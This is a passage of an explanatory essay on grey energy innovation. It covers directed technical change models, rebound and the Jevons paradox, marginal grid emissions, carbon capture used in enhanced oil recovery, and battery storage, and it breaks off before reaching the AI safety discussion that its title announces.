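# Grey innovation in energy: efficiency, carbon capture, batteries and rebound effects, and what they suggest for AI safety work

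## What clean, dirty and grey mean in energy innovation

In environmental economics, grey innovation lowers a fossil-fuel technology's emissions per unit of use and also makes the technology more attractive. The standard example is a car engine that burns less petrol per kilometre. Clean innovation improves a technology that replaces fossil fuels, such as an electric car, while dirty innovation makes a fossil-fuel technology cheaper or better without lowering its emissions per unit of use. Governments use public money to steer energy research, and it is not obvious whether they should fund more grey innovation or less.

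Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, define all three terms in a model of the car market. Drivers buy either a car plus petrol or a car plus electricity, and manufacturers do research before they sell. Research that makes petrol cars cheaper to build is dirty, because the lower price leads people to buy more of them and burn more fuel. Research that makes a petrol car go further on a litre is grey. Any improvement to the electric car is clean, because it draws buyers away from petrol. An earlier version of the paper, *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2012), explains why such fuel-saving research is called grey. Each car uses less fuel, but fossil-fuel cars become cheaper to own and run, so people buy more of them, and the effect on the environment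 is ambiguous. The paper's example of a grey invention is electronic fuel injection, which meters the fuel so that the engine wastes less, and its example of a purely dirty one is a twelve-cylinder engine.

### The model behind the labels

This way of sorting technologies comes from the theory of directed technical change, which is about how prices, policy and past research steer innovation towards one technology or another. Older climate models took technical progress as given, so the main policy question was how high to set the carbon price. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) built a model in which researchers choose what to work on, and this changed the policy advice.

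In the model, producers make one final good from a clean input and a dirty one, for example electricity from wind and electricity from coal. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily producers swap one input for the other, and the two are substitutes when ε is above 1. Workers and machines produce each input. In every period, each scientist picks a sector and tries to improve a machine there. A scientist who succeeds raises the machine's quality by a fixed proportion and earns one period of monopoly profit. The next scientist in that sector starts from the improved machine.

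Scientists go where they expect the larger profit, so everything turns on the ratio of expected profit in clean research to expected profit in dirty research:

Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

Here η is the chance that a research project succeeds, p the price of the input, L the number of workers in the sector, A the quality its machines have already reached, and α the weight of machines in production. The price term favours the less advanced sector, whose product is scarce and therefore expensive. The size and quality terms favour the more advanced sector, because a sector with more workers is a bigger market for a new machine, and an improvement to an already good machine is worth more. When the inputs are substitutes, the size and quality effects outweigh the price effect. With equal chances of success, and ignoring a small feedback from the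 current period's own research, the ratio simplifies to (A_c / A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1)).

Some invented numbers show how strong the pull is. Suppose dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones, α is one third and ε is 3. A scientist in the clean sector can then expect about 40 percent of the profit available in the dirty one. Everybody works on dirty machines, the gap widens, and next year the clean sector looks worse still. Economists call this path dependence. Without intervention, dirty production in the model grows without limit until environmental quality reaches zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call an environmental disaster. (They assume here that the fuel never runs short. If it does, its rising price can push research into the clean sector without any policy.)

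A subsidy to clean research breaks the loop. In the invented example, it would have to add a little over 150 percent to clean profits at the start, and less each year as clean machines caught up. Once clean machines are far enough ahead, scientists stay in the clean sector without the subsidy, and the government can end it. Delay makes the subsidy more expensive because the gap it has to close widens every year.

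This optimistic result holds only if the inputs are close substitutes, with ε at least 1/(1−α), or 1.5 in the example, and the environment starts in good enough condition. With weaker substitutes, a temporary subsidy still moves all the scientists into clean research, but dirty production keeps growing, and only permanent regulation prevents disaster. If the two inputs are complements, so that more of one raises the need for the other, long-run growth has to stop to prevent disaster.

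Acemoglu and colleagues also found that the best policy combines a carbon tax with a research subsidy. The tax addresses current emissions, while the subsidy is needed because inventors aren't paid for the knowledge that later researchers build on. A government could try to use the tax alone, but it would usually have to set a higher tax, and people would give up more consumption than necessary.

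### Why the advice needs technologies that can be sorted

The model represents the clean sector with an equation, but a ministry reviewing a grant application for a better gas turbine has to decide which sector the turbine belongs to.

The right policy depends on whether research replaces dirty technology or only makes it cleaner. Acemoglu and colleagues analysed a variant of their model with only one kind of machine, which scientists can make either more productive or less polluting. In this variant, subsidies for pollution-cutting research can still prevent a disaster, but they slow long-run growth because they draw scientists away from improving productivity. They also have to be permanent, because the research complements dirty technology instead of replacing it. A power plant with a cleaner chimney still burns fossil fuel, so however much chimneys improve, the market never takes over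 and the subsidy can't end.

The two cases differ in whether clean technology replaces dirty technology, not in whether pollution per unit of output falls. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that their main model can also describe a single production process that gets cleaner over time, as long as it does so because clean machines take over tasks from dirty ones. This kind of replacement is harder to identify in a grant application than an emissions figure is.

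The case for a research subsidy is much weaker when the research saves energy in general. *Green Innovation and Climate Policies* (Hémous, 2024), a lecture by one of the economists behind the 2012 model, treats energy as a complement to labour and capital. Research then flows towards whichever technology has fallen behind, so the economy does not get locked into advancing only one. The best policy may not include a research subsidy, and it can rely mostly on a carbon tax.

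Even a carbon tax has a less predictable effect on grey innovation. A higher fuel price encourages grey research by making each litre saved worth more, but discourages it by shrinking the market for petrol cars. Aghion and colleagues therefore predicted that higher fuel prices would raise clean innovation and lower dirty innovation, but made no general prediction for grey.

Three technologies account for most of the difficulty in classifying energy innovation as clean, dirty or grey. One is the efficient engine, which is grey in the original sense. Aghion and colleagues acknowledged that they could not perfectly separate such inventions from purely dirty ones in patent records.

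Carbon capture takes carbon dioxide out of the exhaust of a power plant or factory before it reaches the air, while the plant goes on burning fuel. Jee and Srivastav (2024), in *Knowledge spillovers between clean and dirty technologies*, class it as clean because they define clean technologies as those that mitigate greenhouse gas emissions. But when they traced citations between US patents, carbon capture was among the clean fields with the most direct links to dirty ones. This fits poorly with the 2012 model, in which clean and dirty knowledge advance separately. Carbon capture looks much more like the chimney variant. The oil industry also buys the captured gas and injects it into old fields to push out more oil.

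A grid battery burns no fuel. It stores electricity and releases it later, so its effect on emissions depends on which power plants increase output to charge it and which can reduce output when it discharges. The engine is called grey because it could raise or lower total emissions. The same is true of carbon capture and batteries, though calling them grey stretches the word.

### Emissions per use, times use

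The ambiguity is easiest to see in an identity:

total emissions = emissions per unit of use × amount of use

Total emissions equal emissions per unit of use times the amount of use. This is a shorter version of the Kaya identity, which Hémous uses to break a country's emissions into population, income per person, energy per unit of income and emissions per unit of energy. Dirty innovation increases use without changing emissions per unit, so emissions rise. Clean innovation reduces use of the fossil technology. Grey innovation lowers emissions per unit but increases use. For example, an engine that emits 20 percent less per kilometre cuts total emissions if driving stays the same, leaves them unchanged if driving rises by 25 percent (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and increases them if driving rises by more than that.

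"Use" has to cover more than one driver's mileage. It also includes driving by people who buy a petrol car because it has become cheap to run, including those who would otherwise have bought an electric one.

Economists measure the loss from extra use with the rebound effect. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, defines it as

R = 1 − actual saving / potential saving

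where the potential saving is what an engineer would expect if nobody changed their behaviour. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A better model should save 10. If people respond by using 1 kilowatt-hour more than the engineer assumed, the actual saving is 9, and R is 1 − 9/10, or 10 percent. Had they used 12 more, the actual saving would be minus 2 and the rebound 120 percent. Any rebound above 100 percent is called backfire, or the Jevons paradox after the economist who argued for it in 1865; it requires use to grow more than in proportion to the gain in efficiency. Rebound can also be negative, when the economy saves more energy than the engineer promised.

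Estimates of the rebound depend on which consequences are counted. The direct rebound is the extra energy used when the owner of the new air conditioner runs it longer. The indirect rebound includes the energy used to provide whatever the owner buys with the money saved on the bill, which might be books or a flight. The economy-wide rebound adds the effects of changes in prices, wages and growth.

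The source of an efficiency improvement also matters. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a free technical breakthrough from an improvement that a regulation forces on manufacturers. The regulated product may cost more, or differ in size or capacity, and people react to those changes as well as to the efficiency. Stern reviews only technology that lowers costs, so his conclusions do not apply directly to expensive efficiency mandates.

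The rebound discussed so far is in energy use. Rebound in emissions is usually proportional to it, as Gillingham and colleagues note, but not when people switch fuels. For electricity, rebound in emissions depends on which power plants respond to the change in demand.

### Average and marginal emissions

On a grid that gets half its power from nuclear plants and half from coal, the average emissions per unit of electricity are half those of a coal plant. If someone plugs in a heater when the nuclear plants are already at full capacity, a coal plant burns more, so each unit of electricity the heater uses causes twice the average emissions. Emissions from the plants that change their output when demand changes slightly are called marginal emissions. *Retail electricity costs and emissions incentives are misaligned* (2025) gives the rule that the average rate suits an existing load that will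 not change, while the marginal rate suits any decision that will raise or lower demand. Adopting a new technology is such a decision, so the marginal rate applies.

The gap between marginal and average emissions is large in real grids. *State-dependent marginal emission factors with autoregressive components* (Panico, Burlinson and Grossi, 2026) cites an estimate for Great Britain in 2002–2009 of about 690 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour at the margin, against an average of 510. Using the average would have understated both the benefit of saving electricity and the harm of using more by about a quarter. The paper also cites work on the United States in which marginal emissions rose while average emissions fell. The two can differ because existing hydropower, nuclear and renewable plants lower the average but don't respond to new demand, as *Are EVs Cleaner Than We Think?* (2025)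 explains for the western United States.

Marginal emissions also change by the hour. *The Untapped Potential of Smart Charging* (2025) reports that in California they range from about zero, when the grid is discarding surplus solar power, to about 400 kilograms per megawatt-hour, when a gas plant supplies the extra power. A battery that charges on the surplus and later displaces the gas plant can therefore avoid a lot of emissions. The same battery can avoid much less on the Arizona Public Service grid, where coal or gas is usually at the margin and the rate varies little. Using hourly US data for 2019–2025, Panico and colleagues found that the country's grid switches between a state with gas at the margin and one with coal, a pattern that an annual average hides.

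Marginal emission rates also depend on the time horizon. In the short run the set of power plants is fixed, but over some years new demand leads companies to build new plants, many of them wind and solar. Gagnon, Bistline and colleagues (2022), in *Short-run marginal emission rates omit important impacts of electric-sector interventions*, made this objection to a study that had applied a short-run rate of 591 kilograms per megawatt-hour to US targets for electric vehicles. Their own long-run estimate was 286 to 336, and lower still if drivers charged mostly by day. They did not object to marginal rates in general, and they accepted that long-run rates have limitations too. But the choice of time horizon alone changes the estimate by a factor of nearly two, which is enough to change the assessment of a technology.

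### Three views of grey innovation

These definitions are compatible with three views. The favourable view is that efficiency, carbon capture and batteries cut emissions because they greatly reduce emissions per unit of use and increase use only modestly. Gillingham and colleagues, who found little support for backfire, are close to this view on efficiency. The critical view is that whatever makes fossil fuels more attractive prolongs or enlarges their use, and Hémous warns that intermediate technologies such as natural gas may backfire. The conditional view is that there is no general answer, because whether emissions rise or fall depends on demand, prices and what the technology displaces. This is consistent with Stern's reading that rebound theory puts little constraint on the size of the effect. Evidence can address the questions behind the disagreement: whether patents can be sorted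 into the three groups, how much of an efficiency gain people take back, whether oil produced with captured carbon dioxide replaces other oil or adds to it, whether the promise of capture delays emissions cuts, and which power plants run harder when a battery charges.

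## The case that efficiency, carbon capture and batteries cut emissions

Supporters of grey innovation expect extra use to cancel only part of the gain, and they count the extra use from efficiency as a benefit.

### Extra use as a benefit

Gillingham and colleagues think policy debates give backfire largely unwarranted attention. They expect total rebound to stay under 60 percent in most cases, partly for a theoretical reason. When efficient cars reduce the demand for oil, its price falls and other people buy more of it. This can cancel much of the saving but never all of it, because if consumption returned to its old level, the price would too, and nobody would have a reason to buy the extra oil.

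Cheaper energy services could also shift the whole economy towards activities that use energy. This would cause backfire only if people were very willing to swap other things for energy services, for example by spending much of their food and clothing budget on driving. Gillingham and colleagues think energy mostly complements other goods, labour and machines, so they expect the shift to be small. They are least sure whether efficiency speeds up innovation and growth in general, because there is hardly any evidence on it. Their case against backfire depends on this effect being modest.

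The rest of their case is about welfare. In an invented example, a driver covers 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that uses 10 cents of petrol and emits 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. A new engine cuts both by a fifth at no extra cost, and the driver now covers 11,000 kilometres. Emissions fall from 2,000 kilograms to 1,760. Without the extra driving they would have fallen to 1,600, so the rebound is 40 percent. The driver saves 200 dollars a year on the old trips. The driver makes the new trips at 8 cents a kilometre but didn't at 10, so they must be worth between 8 and 10 cents a kilometre. On average they are worth about 1 cent per kilometre more than they cost, or 10 dollars a year. Rejecting the engine because of rebound would mean giving up the driver's gain of 210 dollars a year and a 240-kilogram cut in annual emissions.

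Gillingham and colleagues conclude that rebound is a benefit of an efficiency policy unless it severely harms people other than the user, as when an air conditioner runs longer on particularly dirty electricity. They advise governments to count the gains and losses from extra use when assessing a policy, and they think that measures to suppress rebound probably do more harm than good. The Breakthrough Institute's *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound*, a commentary that otherwise calls for more attention to rebound, agrees with them on this. In a shorter essay, *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner describe LED lighting as a step in the right direction on both global warming and poverty.

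In the invented example, the extra driving emits 160 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so damage of a little over 60 dollars a tonne would outweigh the 10 dollars of benefit. The US government pays companies 85 dollars for each tonne they capture. If that is a fair price for the damage, the extra trips are a small net loss, unless a fuel tax already charges drivers for the damage. The engine as a whole is still a clear gain. The welfare argument therefore supports accepting efficiency despite rebound more strongly than it supports the claim that rebound itself does good.

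### Free inventions and forced improvements

The engine in the example cost nothing, so it is what Gillingham and colleagues call a zero-cost breakthrough. Researchers usually infer rebound from how people respond to fuel prices when everything else about the product stays the same, which amounts to studying a zero-cost breakthrough. But governments mostly raise efficiency by imposing standards on manufacturers.

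Suppose a standard brings in the better engine and adds 150 dollars a year to the cost of owning the car. The driver then saves 60 dollars a year instead of 210 and has less to spend on flights. If the standard adds 250 dollars, the driver is 40 dollars worse off and has to cut back on something. An expensive enough policy can therefore have negative rebound. A change in size can instead increase rebound, because a smaller, more efficient air conditioner may fit windows that the old model did not, and people may then use more cooling.

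For these reasons, an estimate from one setting may not apply in the other. Gillingham and colleagues say that confusing the two has led to exaggerated claims about rebound. A low rebound can also come with a loss of welfare. If people use less energy because a regulation has made them poorer, the energy saving is larger but the welfare gain is smaller. A government that judged efficiency standards only by energy savings would therefore have a reason to prefer expensive ones.

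### Oil money for carbon storage

The case for carbon capture is mainly about what it makes possible later. It concerns enhanced oil recovery (CO2-EOR), in which oil companies inject carbon dioxide into old fields to extract more oil. Ordinary production, including flooding the field with water, leaves 50 to 70 percent of the oil in the rock. Much of the injected carbon dioxide stays underground. For permanent storage without oil production, companies would mostly use saline formations, which are deep layers of porous rock filled with salty water.

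The Clean Air Task Force (2019), in *Leveraging Enhanced Oil Recovery for Large-Scale Saline Storage of CO₂*, argues that saline storage will not develop by itself because nobody is required to do it and it doesn't pay well enough. At the time, a US tax credit offered 50 dollars a tonne for saline storage and 35 for carbon dioxide used in enhanced oil recovery, each for only 12 years. An oil company also pays for the carbon dioxide, and keeps paying after the credit ends. Núñez-López and Moskal (2019), in *Potential of CO2-EOR for Near-Term Decarbonization*, report that the most common price in the literature is 40 dollars a tonne. At that price, a plant selling to an oil field received 75 dollars a tonne including the credit, against 50 for saline storage. Núñez-López and Moskal also name three North American plants where sales of carbon dioxide covered the cost of capturing and transporting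 it.

According to the Clean Air Task Force, this revenue has two lasting effects. Capture gets cheaper as companies build more of it, just as German demand for solar panels helped Chinese manufacturers lower their costs. The revenue also helps build capture plants and pipelines that operators could keep using to inject the gas into saline formations, which often lie directly beneath oil fields. The group calls this stacked storage. Some wells could serve both the oil field and the saline formation, given the extra permits. The United States already has more than 5,000 miles of carbon dioxide pipeline. The National Petroleum Council (2022), an oil industry advisory body, credits businesses that inject the gas to extract oil with starting an industry that gave the country about 85 percent of the world's carbon dioxide pipelines and 80 percent of its capture capacity.

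The pipelines support the argument less than their length suggests. Núñez-López and Moskal report that in the mid-2010s, more than three-quarters of the carbon dioxide used in North American oil recovery came from natural underground deposits. Much of the network therefore carries gas that would otherwise have stayed underground, and it would have to connect to power plants and factories before it could cut emissions.

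The Clean Air Task Force also addresses the worry that operators will keep producing oil. It answers that oil fields will run out of room for carbon dioxide. They could hold about 140 billion tonnes worldwide, while climate scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 degrees require storing 350 billion to 1.2 trillion. The group estimates that oil fields in the southern United States have room for about 5 billion tonnes. But North American operators used only about 60 million tonnes a year in the mid-2010s, and at that rate the space would last more than 80 years. If every US capture project announced by early 2025 sent its carbon dioxide there, the fields would fill in about 25 years. The limit would therefore force a switch to saline storage only after capture had grown greatly.

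Until then the switch depends on financial incentives, which have changed. The Carbon Capture Coalition, in *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025), lists the credits for CO2 captured from factories and power plants under successive laws. In 2022 Congress raised them to 85 dollars a tonne for saline storage and 60 for oil recovery, and in 2025 it raised the oil recovery credit to 85. With the same 40 dollars from the oil company, CO2-EOR had an advantage over saline storage of 25 dollars a tonne under the 2018 law and 15 under the 2022 law, and now has one of 40. The current credit therefore makes capture plants easier to finance, which the argument depends on, but it also gives their owners less reason to leave the oil business.

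The Carbon Capture Coalition, whose members include the oil company Occidental and the Clean Air Task Force, took no common position on the higher credit for oil recovery. Its director, Jessie Stolark, said in S&P Global's *Trump's budget bill to boost carbon capture subsidy for oil producers* (2025) that long-term storage was still "where the industry is moving". The Coalition's *2025 Federal Policy Blueprint* (2025) gives this some support, reporting that more than half of the announced capture projects intended to use saline storage. Earth Track's *Surging Subsidies for Enhanced Oil Recovery* (2026), a critical policy brief, instead cites an official US projection that more than 90 percent of the carbon dioxide supply through 2050 will go to oil recovery. Both could be right, because projects are easy to announce and the Coalition itself warned that inflation had put most of the announced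 ones at risk of cancellation.

Several professors at Imperial College London conditionally support CO2-EOR as a bridge. In *Extended 45Q Tax Credit in Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill*, they say that under standard practice, burning the extra oil emits more carbon dioxide than the field stores. They expect a climate benefit if operators store much more gas per barrel and keep storing it long after oil production stops, and they want regulators to check the accounts. Other supporters think the oil already reduces emissions because it replaces oil from elsewhere. The Clean Air Task Force's *CO₂ EOR Yields a 37% Reduction in CO₂ Emitted Per Barrel* relies on an International Energy Agency calculation that counts this replacement. Someone could make the infrastructure argument without that claim, by accepting higher emissions from the oil now in return for cheap storage later, but the argument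 still depends on that storage happening.

Supporters of carbon capture have argued since at least 2011 that oil recovery would lower the cost of capture and build a network useful beyond oil fields. Food & Water Watch, which opposes carbon capture, traces the argument to campaigns including that year's National Enhanced Oil Recovery Initiative, which brought together environmental groups and companies such as the coal producer Arch Coal.

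### Batteries and the plants that companies build

Many studies find that adding batteries to a grid raises emissions. The usual explanation is that owners charge them at night, when power is cheap and often comes from coal or gas, and sell the stored power at the evening peak. Bistline and Young criticize these studies in *Emissions Impacts of Future Battery Storage Deployment on Regional Power Systems* (2020) for keeping the set of power plants fixed. They distinguish the dispatch effect, which is the change in how existing plants run, from the investment effect, which is the change in which plants companies build. This resembles the distinction between short-run and long-run marginal emissions.

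The investment effect works through prices. A battery raises power prices when it charges, by adding demand, and lowers them when it discharges, by adding supply. If it charges at noon and discharges in the evening, solar farms can sell power that would otherwise have been wasted or sold for very little, and gas plants lose some of their most profitable hours. Over the years, investors therefore build more solar farms and fewer gas plants. In Bistline and Young's model, the investment effect outweighs the dispatch effect, although total emissions can still rise or fall. In *The ambiguous impact of battery storage on emissions* (pv magazine, 2020), Bistline said that earlier work probably understates how much batteries reduce emissions.

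Mallapragada, Sepulveda and Jenkins (2020), in *Long-run system value of battery energy storage in future grids*, also found that batteries replace gas capacity, but that each gigawatt of storage replaces less than a gigawatt of gas plant. They modelled batteries that can run for two, four or eight hours.

The claim that batteries make wind and solar more valuable is less well supported. Butters, Dorsey and Gowrisankaran modelled the Californian electricity market with data from 2016 to 2019, and summarise the results in Microeconomic Insights' *Battery storage policy and markets*. They found that 1,000 megawatt-hours of storage would reduce the yearly revenue of plants that can run on demand, many of them gas-fired, by about 126 million dollars, and that of solar and wind by 14 million. Batteries raised midday prices only slightly, and they lowered prices in the late afternoon, when solar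 farms were still producing a lot. The study did find that renewables and batteries reinforce each other, but the effect it describes runs from renewables to batteries. More solar power widens the gap between midday and evening prices, which makes batteries more profitable. Bistline and Young's argument depends on batteries also making renewables more valuable.

The case for batteries also depends on wind and solar being cheap compared with gas, because a battery raises the value of whatever it charges from, including a coal plant. Bistline and Young acknowledge this, and regard storage as having less influence on emissions than climate policy and the cost of renewables. The 2025 US law made that condition harder to meet by phasing out the subsidies for solar and wind, while keeping the 30 percent tax credit for batteries through 2033.

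### Equipment that will run for decades

All three arguments rest on the view that fossil equipment already exists in huge quantities and will keep running for a long time, so lower emissions per unit are worth having now. Núñez-López and Moskal state this view most directly. Fossil fuels supplied about 80 percent of the world's energy when they wrote, and they feared that a sudden change could destabilise the global economy. They argued that oil produced with captured carbon dioxide would fuel the existing system with lower carbon emissions and allow more time for lasting solutions. They also stressed that in their model of a Mississippi oil field, the net reductions came in the first years of operation, when they thought cuts were most urgent.

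Petrol cars on the road today will burn fuel until they are scrapped, and a grid with many gas plants will use them while replacements are being built. The case for cutting emissions from existing technology is strongest for steel, cement and chemicals. Núñez-López and Moskal call emissions from these industries "locked-in" because they see carbon capture as the only way to eliminate them. If they are right, closing a cement works in one country would mostly move production elsewhere.

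For equipment that does have a clean replacement, the argument depends on how long the equipment would have lasted without the improvement. Suppose a device cuts a plant's yearly emissions by a fraction c, output stays the same, and the plant would otherwise have run for T more years. If it now runs for T′ years, its total emissions are lower only when

(1 − c) × T′ < T

If the plant has 20 years left and the device cuts its emissions by 80 percent, it could run for up to 100 years before it emitted more than it would have without the device. With a 20 percent cut, as from a modest gain in efficiency, it could run for only 25. But if the plant would have closed after 4 years, even an 80 percent cut would be cancelled out after 20 years of operation. The Carbon Capture Coalition's blueprint promotes retrofits partly because they let factories and power plants stay open, which protects jobs.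 If a plant was likely to close, estimates of its emissions should also include the years of operation that the retrofit adds.

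## The case that they prolong or enlarge fossil fuel use

Critics think people may respond to a more efficient technology by using so much more of it that total fuel use rises. They also think a better fossil technology can hold back its clean rivals, even if it reduces emissions at first.

### Jevons on engines and iron

The worry that efficiency increases fuel use is older than climate policy. In the 1860s, people in Britain feared that coal would run short, and many expected better engines and furnaces to make it last. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that these improvements would use it up faster. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate the economical use of fuel with lower consumption.

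Jevons reasons that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works times the average amount each one burns. If blast furnaces need less coal to make the same iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable, so investors build more furnaces. Iron gets cheaper and people buy more of it, until the additional furnaces burn more coal than the efficiency gain saves. If this doesn't happen within one industry, Jevons expects it to happen across several, because growth in one industry stimulates others that also burn coal.

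Jevons's main example is the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high", as Jevons put it. Thomas Newcomen's engine could drain flooded mines at a profit only where coal was very cheap. John Smeaton nearly doubled the efficiency of engines of this type, and James Watt more than doubled it again. In 1769, engines raised an average of 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot per bushel of coal. By 1830, the average for engines in Cornwall was 43 million. In the second edition, Jevons suspected that his still higher figures for 1859 used a larger measure of coal, and he reduced his claim from a ten- or fifteenfold improvement to "at least ten-fold".

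Cheaper steam power led to new uses, and Jevons expected more of them. Steam ploughs still cost about as much to run as horses, and coal took up valuable space on ships. He expected a more economical engine to make steam the obvious choice for ploughing and shipping, so coal would do work that animals and wind had done.

The Scottish iron trade gave him numbers. Ironmasters discovered that blowing hot air into the furnace instead of cold cut the coal needed for a ton of iron from seven tons to two or two and a half. Between 1830 and 1863, Scottish output rose from 37,500 tons to 1,160,000. By Jevons's calculation, the coal burned to make it rose from 262,500 tons to 2,320,000, or almost ninefold. (He rounds this up to tenfold.)

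Coal use certainly rose after the hot blast was invented, but backfire means that it rose more than it would have without the invention. Jevons's own table shows Scottish iron output nearly doubling in the 1820s. If output had kept growing at that rate with the old furnaces, it would have reached about 300,000 tons in 1863 and required about 2.1 million tons of coal. On that assumption, the hot blast increased coal use in smelting by only about a tenth. The assumption may overstate the old furnaces' output, since expensive iron might not have sold so well for another 33 years. Jevons also left out the coal burned to work the iron and to run the machines made from it.

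He did not apply the argument to homes. Households burned about a third of Britain's coal, and he thought most of what they saved would be left for later generations.

### Khazzoom, Brookes and Saunders

Energy economists returned to the subject after the oil crises of the 1970s. Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, credits Daniel Khazzoom with bringing the direct rebound to economists' attention in 1980. Len Brookes made the broader claim that efficiency raises the energy use of whole economies. In 1992 Harry Saunders named this claim the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate, although Khazzoom had written only about the direct effect. According to the postulate, if real energy prices stay fixed, efficiency gains will raise energy use above what it would have been without them.

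Gillingham and colleagues argued that a fall in the oil price can never cancel the whole saving. But the postulate holds the price fixed, so backfire has to come from substitution and growth.

*The Energy Rebound Battle*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that is sympathetic to Saunders, describes how he reached his result. He built a simple model of the world economy in which companies could replace labour, capital and materials with energy without limit. When he made energy more productive, he was surprised to see energy use go up. He then tried versions in which this replacement was harder, and found that the size of the energy saving depended entirely on how easily energy could replace the other inputs.

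A simplified growth model shows why. Hold the price of energy and the supply of labour and capital fixed, and let efficiency improve slightly. The rebound is then

R = σ / (1 − s)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy services, such as heat or motion, and the other inputs, and s is the share of energy in total costs. Suppose s is 8 percent. If companies cannot substitute at all, σ is zero and so is the rebound. If σ is 0.4, the rebound is about 43 percent. If σ is 1, it is about 109 percent, which is backfire. In that last case companies always spend the same share of their revenue on energy. Efficiency raises output, so spending on energy rises too, and at a fixed price that means more energy. Any extra investment that follows from the growth would increase the rebound further.

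Whether the postulate holds therefore depends on the value of σ, which economists have to measure. According to Hémous, energy hardly substitutes for other inputs in the short run, but its share of costs is roughly constant in the long run, as it would be if σ were 1. The constant share seems to favour Saunders, but Hémous attributes it to researchers working on ways to save energy when it becomes scarce. If he is right, σ can be well below 1 and a single gain in efficiency need not backfire. Saunders later estimated a rebound of about 60 percent for US industry.

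Sorrell concluded that nobody had verified the postulate. The theory relied on simplified models, such as ones that assume the economy already allocates resources efficiently, and the historical evidence was indirect. He still thought the arguments deserved more attention. He considered backfire more likely for technologies like the steam engine, which producers adopt early and put to many uses.

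### Lovins's reply

Amory Lovins, a leading advocate of energy efficiency, replied to Khazzoom in 1988. Lovins and his co-authors argued that rebound is minor because demand for most energy services responds weakly to price and energy is a small part of what those services cost. Suppose petrol makes up a fifth of the cost of driving. An engine that needs half as much petrol lowers the cost by 10 percent. If people then drive 5 percent more, they use 52.5 percent of the original petrol instead of 50, so the rebound cancels only 5 percent of the expected saving.

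This works well for someone deciding whether to own a car. Someone who already owns one pays for the car and its insurance however far they drive, so petrol makes up more of the cost of an extra trip, and the rebound is larger.

Critics also answer that Lovins's examples come mostly from households in rich countries, where few people would overheat their homes because heating had become cheap. A factory that can make something more cheaply, however, may find many new customers. Issues in Science and Technology puts the share of energy that goes into production at two-thirds, about the same as the share of British coal for which Jevons thought higher consumption would cancel any savings.

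The Breakthrough Institute's *FAQ* on rebound uses one of Lovins's own arguments against him. In 2005 Lovins wrote that efficient buildings typically raise their workers' productivity by 6 to 16 percent. Office workers cost about 100 times as much as the energy their offices use, so a 1 percent gain in productivity is worth as much as the whole energy bill. This makes efficiency an excellent investment, but it also gives the building's owner or tenant far more money to spend on expansion than the energy saving alone would, and some of that expansion will use energy. A small rebound is therefore harder to assume for efficiency measures with a stronger business case.

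### Research follows the market

The innovation argument is about which technology people will have later, whereas the discussion so far has been about how much energy they use with the technology they have. It builds on the 2012 model of clean and dirty research, in which research is path dependent because improving a fossil technology helps it keep its market, which attracts more research on it. Even if the improvement lowers emissions now, the clean alternative may be worse in 20 years than it would otherwise have been. Aghion and colleagues found this kind of path dependence among car manufacturers.

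Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, applied the argument to US shale gas. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made this gas much cheaper to extract, and total US gas production rose by 50 percent between 2007 and 2018. On their own, the new drilling methods are dirty innovation, because the gas burns no more cleanly than before. But a gas plant emits 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, compared with 1.0 for a coal plant. The boom therefore had both effects of grey innovation on fossil-fuel electricity as a whole, lowering emissions per unit and making the electricity cheaper.

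In the model, electricity comes from coal, gas and green energy, which is mainly renewables and nuclear. These sources are substitutes, with an elasticity of 1.86. Electricity and the economy's other inputs are complements, with an elasticity of 0.4. Coal and gas plants need fuel that has to be extracted, while wind and sunshine are free. Scientists choose whether to improve green or fossil-fuel plants, and a fossil improvement helps both coal and gas plants because they share parts such as boilers. The model represents the boom as a doubling of productivity in gas extraction in 2011–2015.

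In the short run, cheap gas replaces coal and some green energy, which lowers average emissions per unit of electricity by 11.5 percent. It also makes electricity cheaper, so people use 8 percent more. Overall, emissions fall by about 4.5 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the extra use as closely related to the Jevons paradox, but here it offsets only part of the reduction.

Cheap gas also raises what scientists can earn from fossil-fuel research relative to green research. Before the boom, a megawatt-hour from gas cost about 78 dollars, of which 61.50 was fuel. Halving the fuel cost cuts the total to about 47 dollars. With the model's elasticity, and everything else unchanged, gas output grows about two and a half times relative to green output. Each megawatt-hour still needs as much plant as before, so the market for gas-plant equipment grows by the same factor relative to the market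 for green equipment. Scientists therefore move to fossil-fuel research, and path dependence reinforces the shift.

The boom's effect depends on how good green technology was at the start. If it was far enough ahead, research still shifts to green energy eventually, but more slowly. If it was far behind, research would have stayed with fossil fuels even without the boom. Between these two cases, the boom creates what Acemoglu and colleagues call a fossil-fuel trap. The economy never moves to clean energy as it otherwise would have, and emissions keep growing instead of falling towards zero.

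In their simulations, US policies of 2006–2020 put the country in the trap. The Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law, gets it out, but only if its support for clean energy is permanent. Congress has since begun to phase out the subsidies for wind and solar, so the more hopeful simulation no longer describes US policy. In both simulations, the boom starts to increase emissions from the power sector in about 2023, and by 2100 they are 30 to 35 percent higher than without it.

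### How strong the shale gas evidence is

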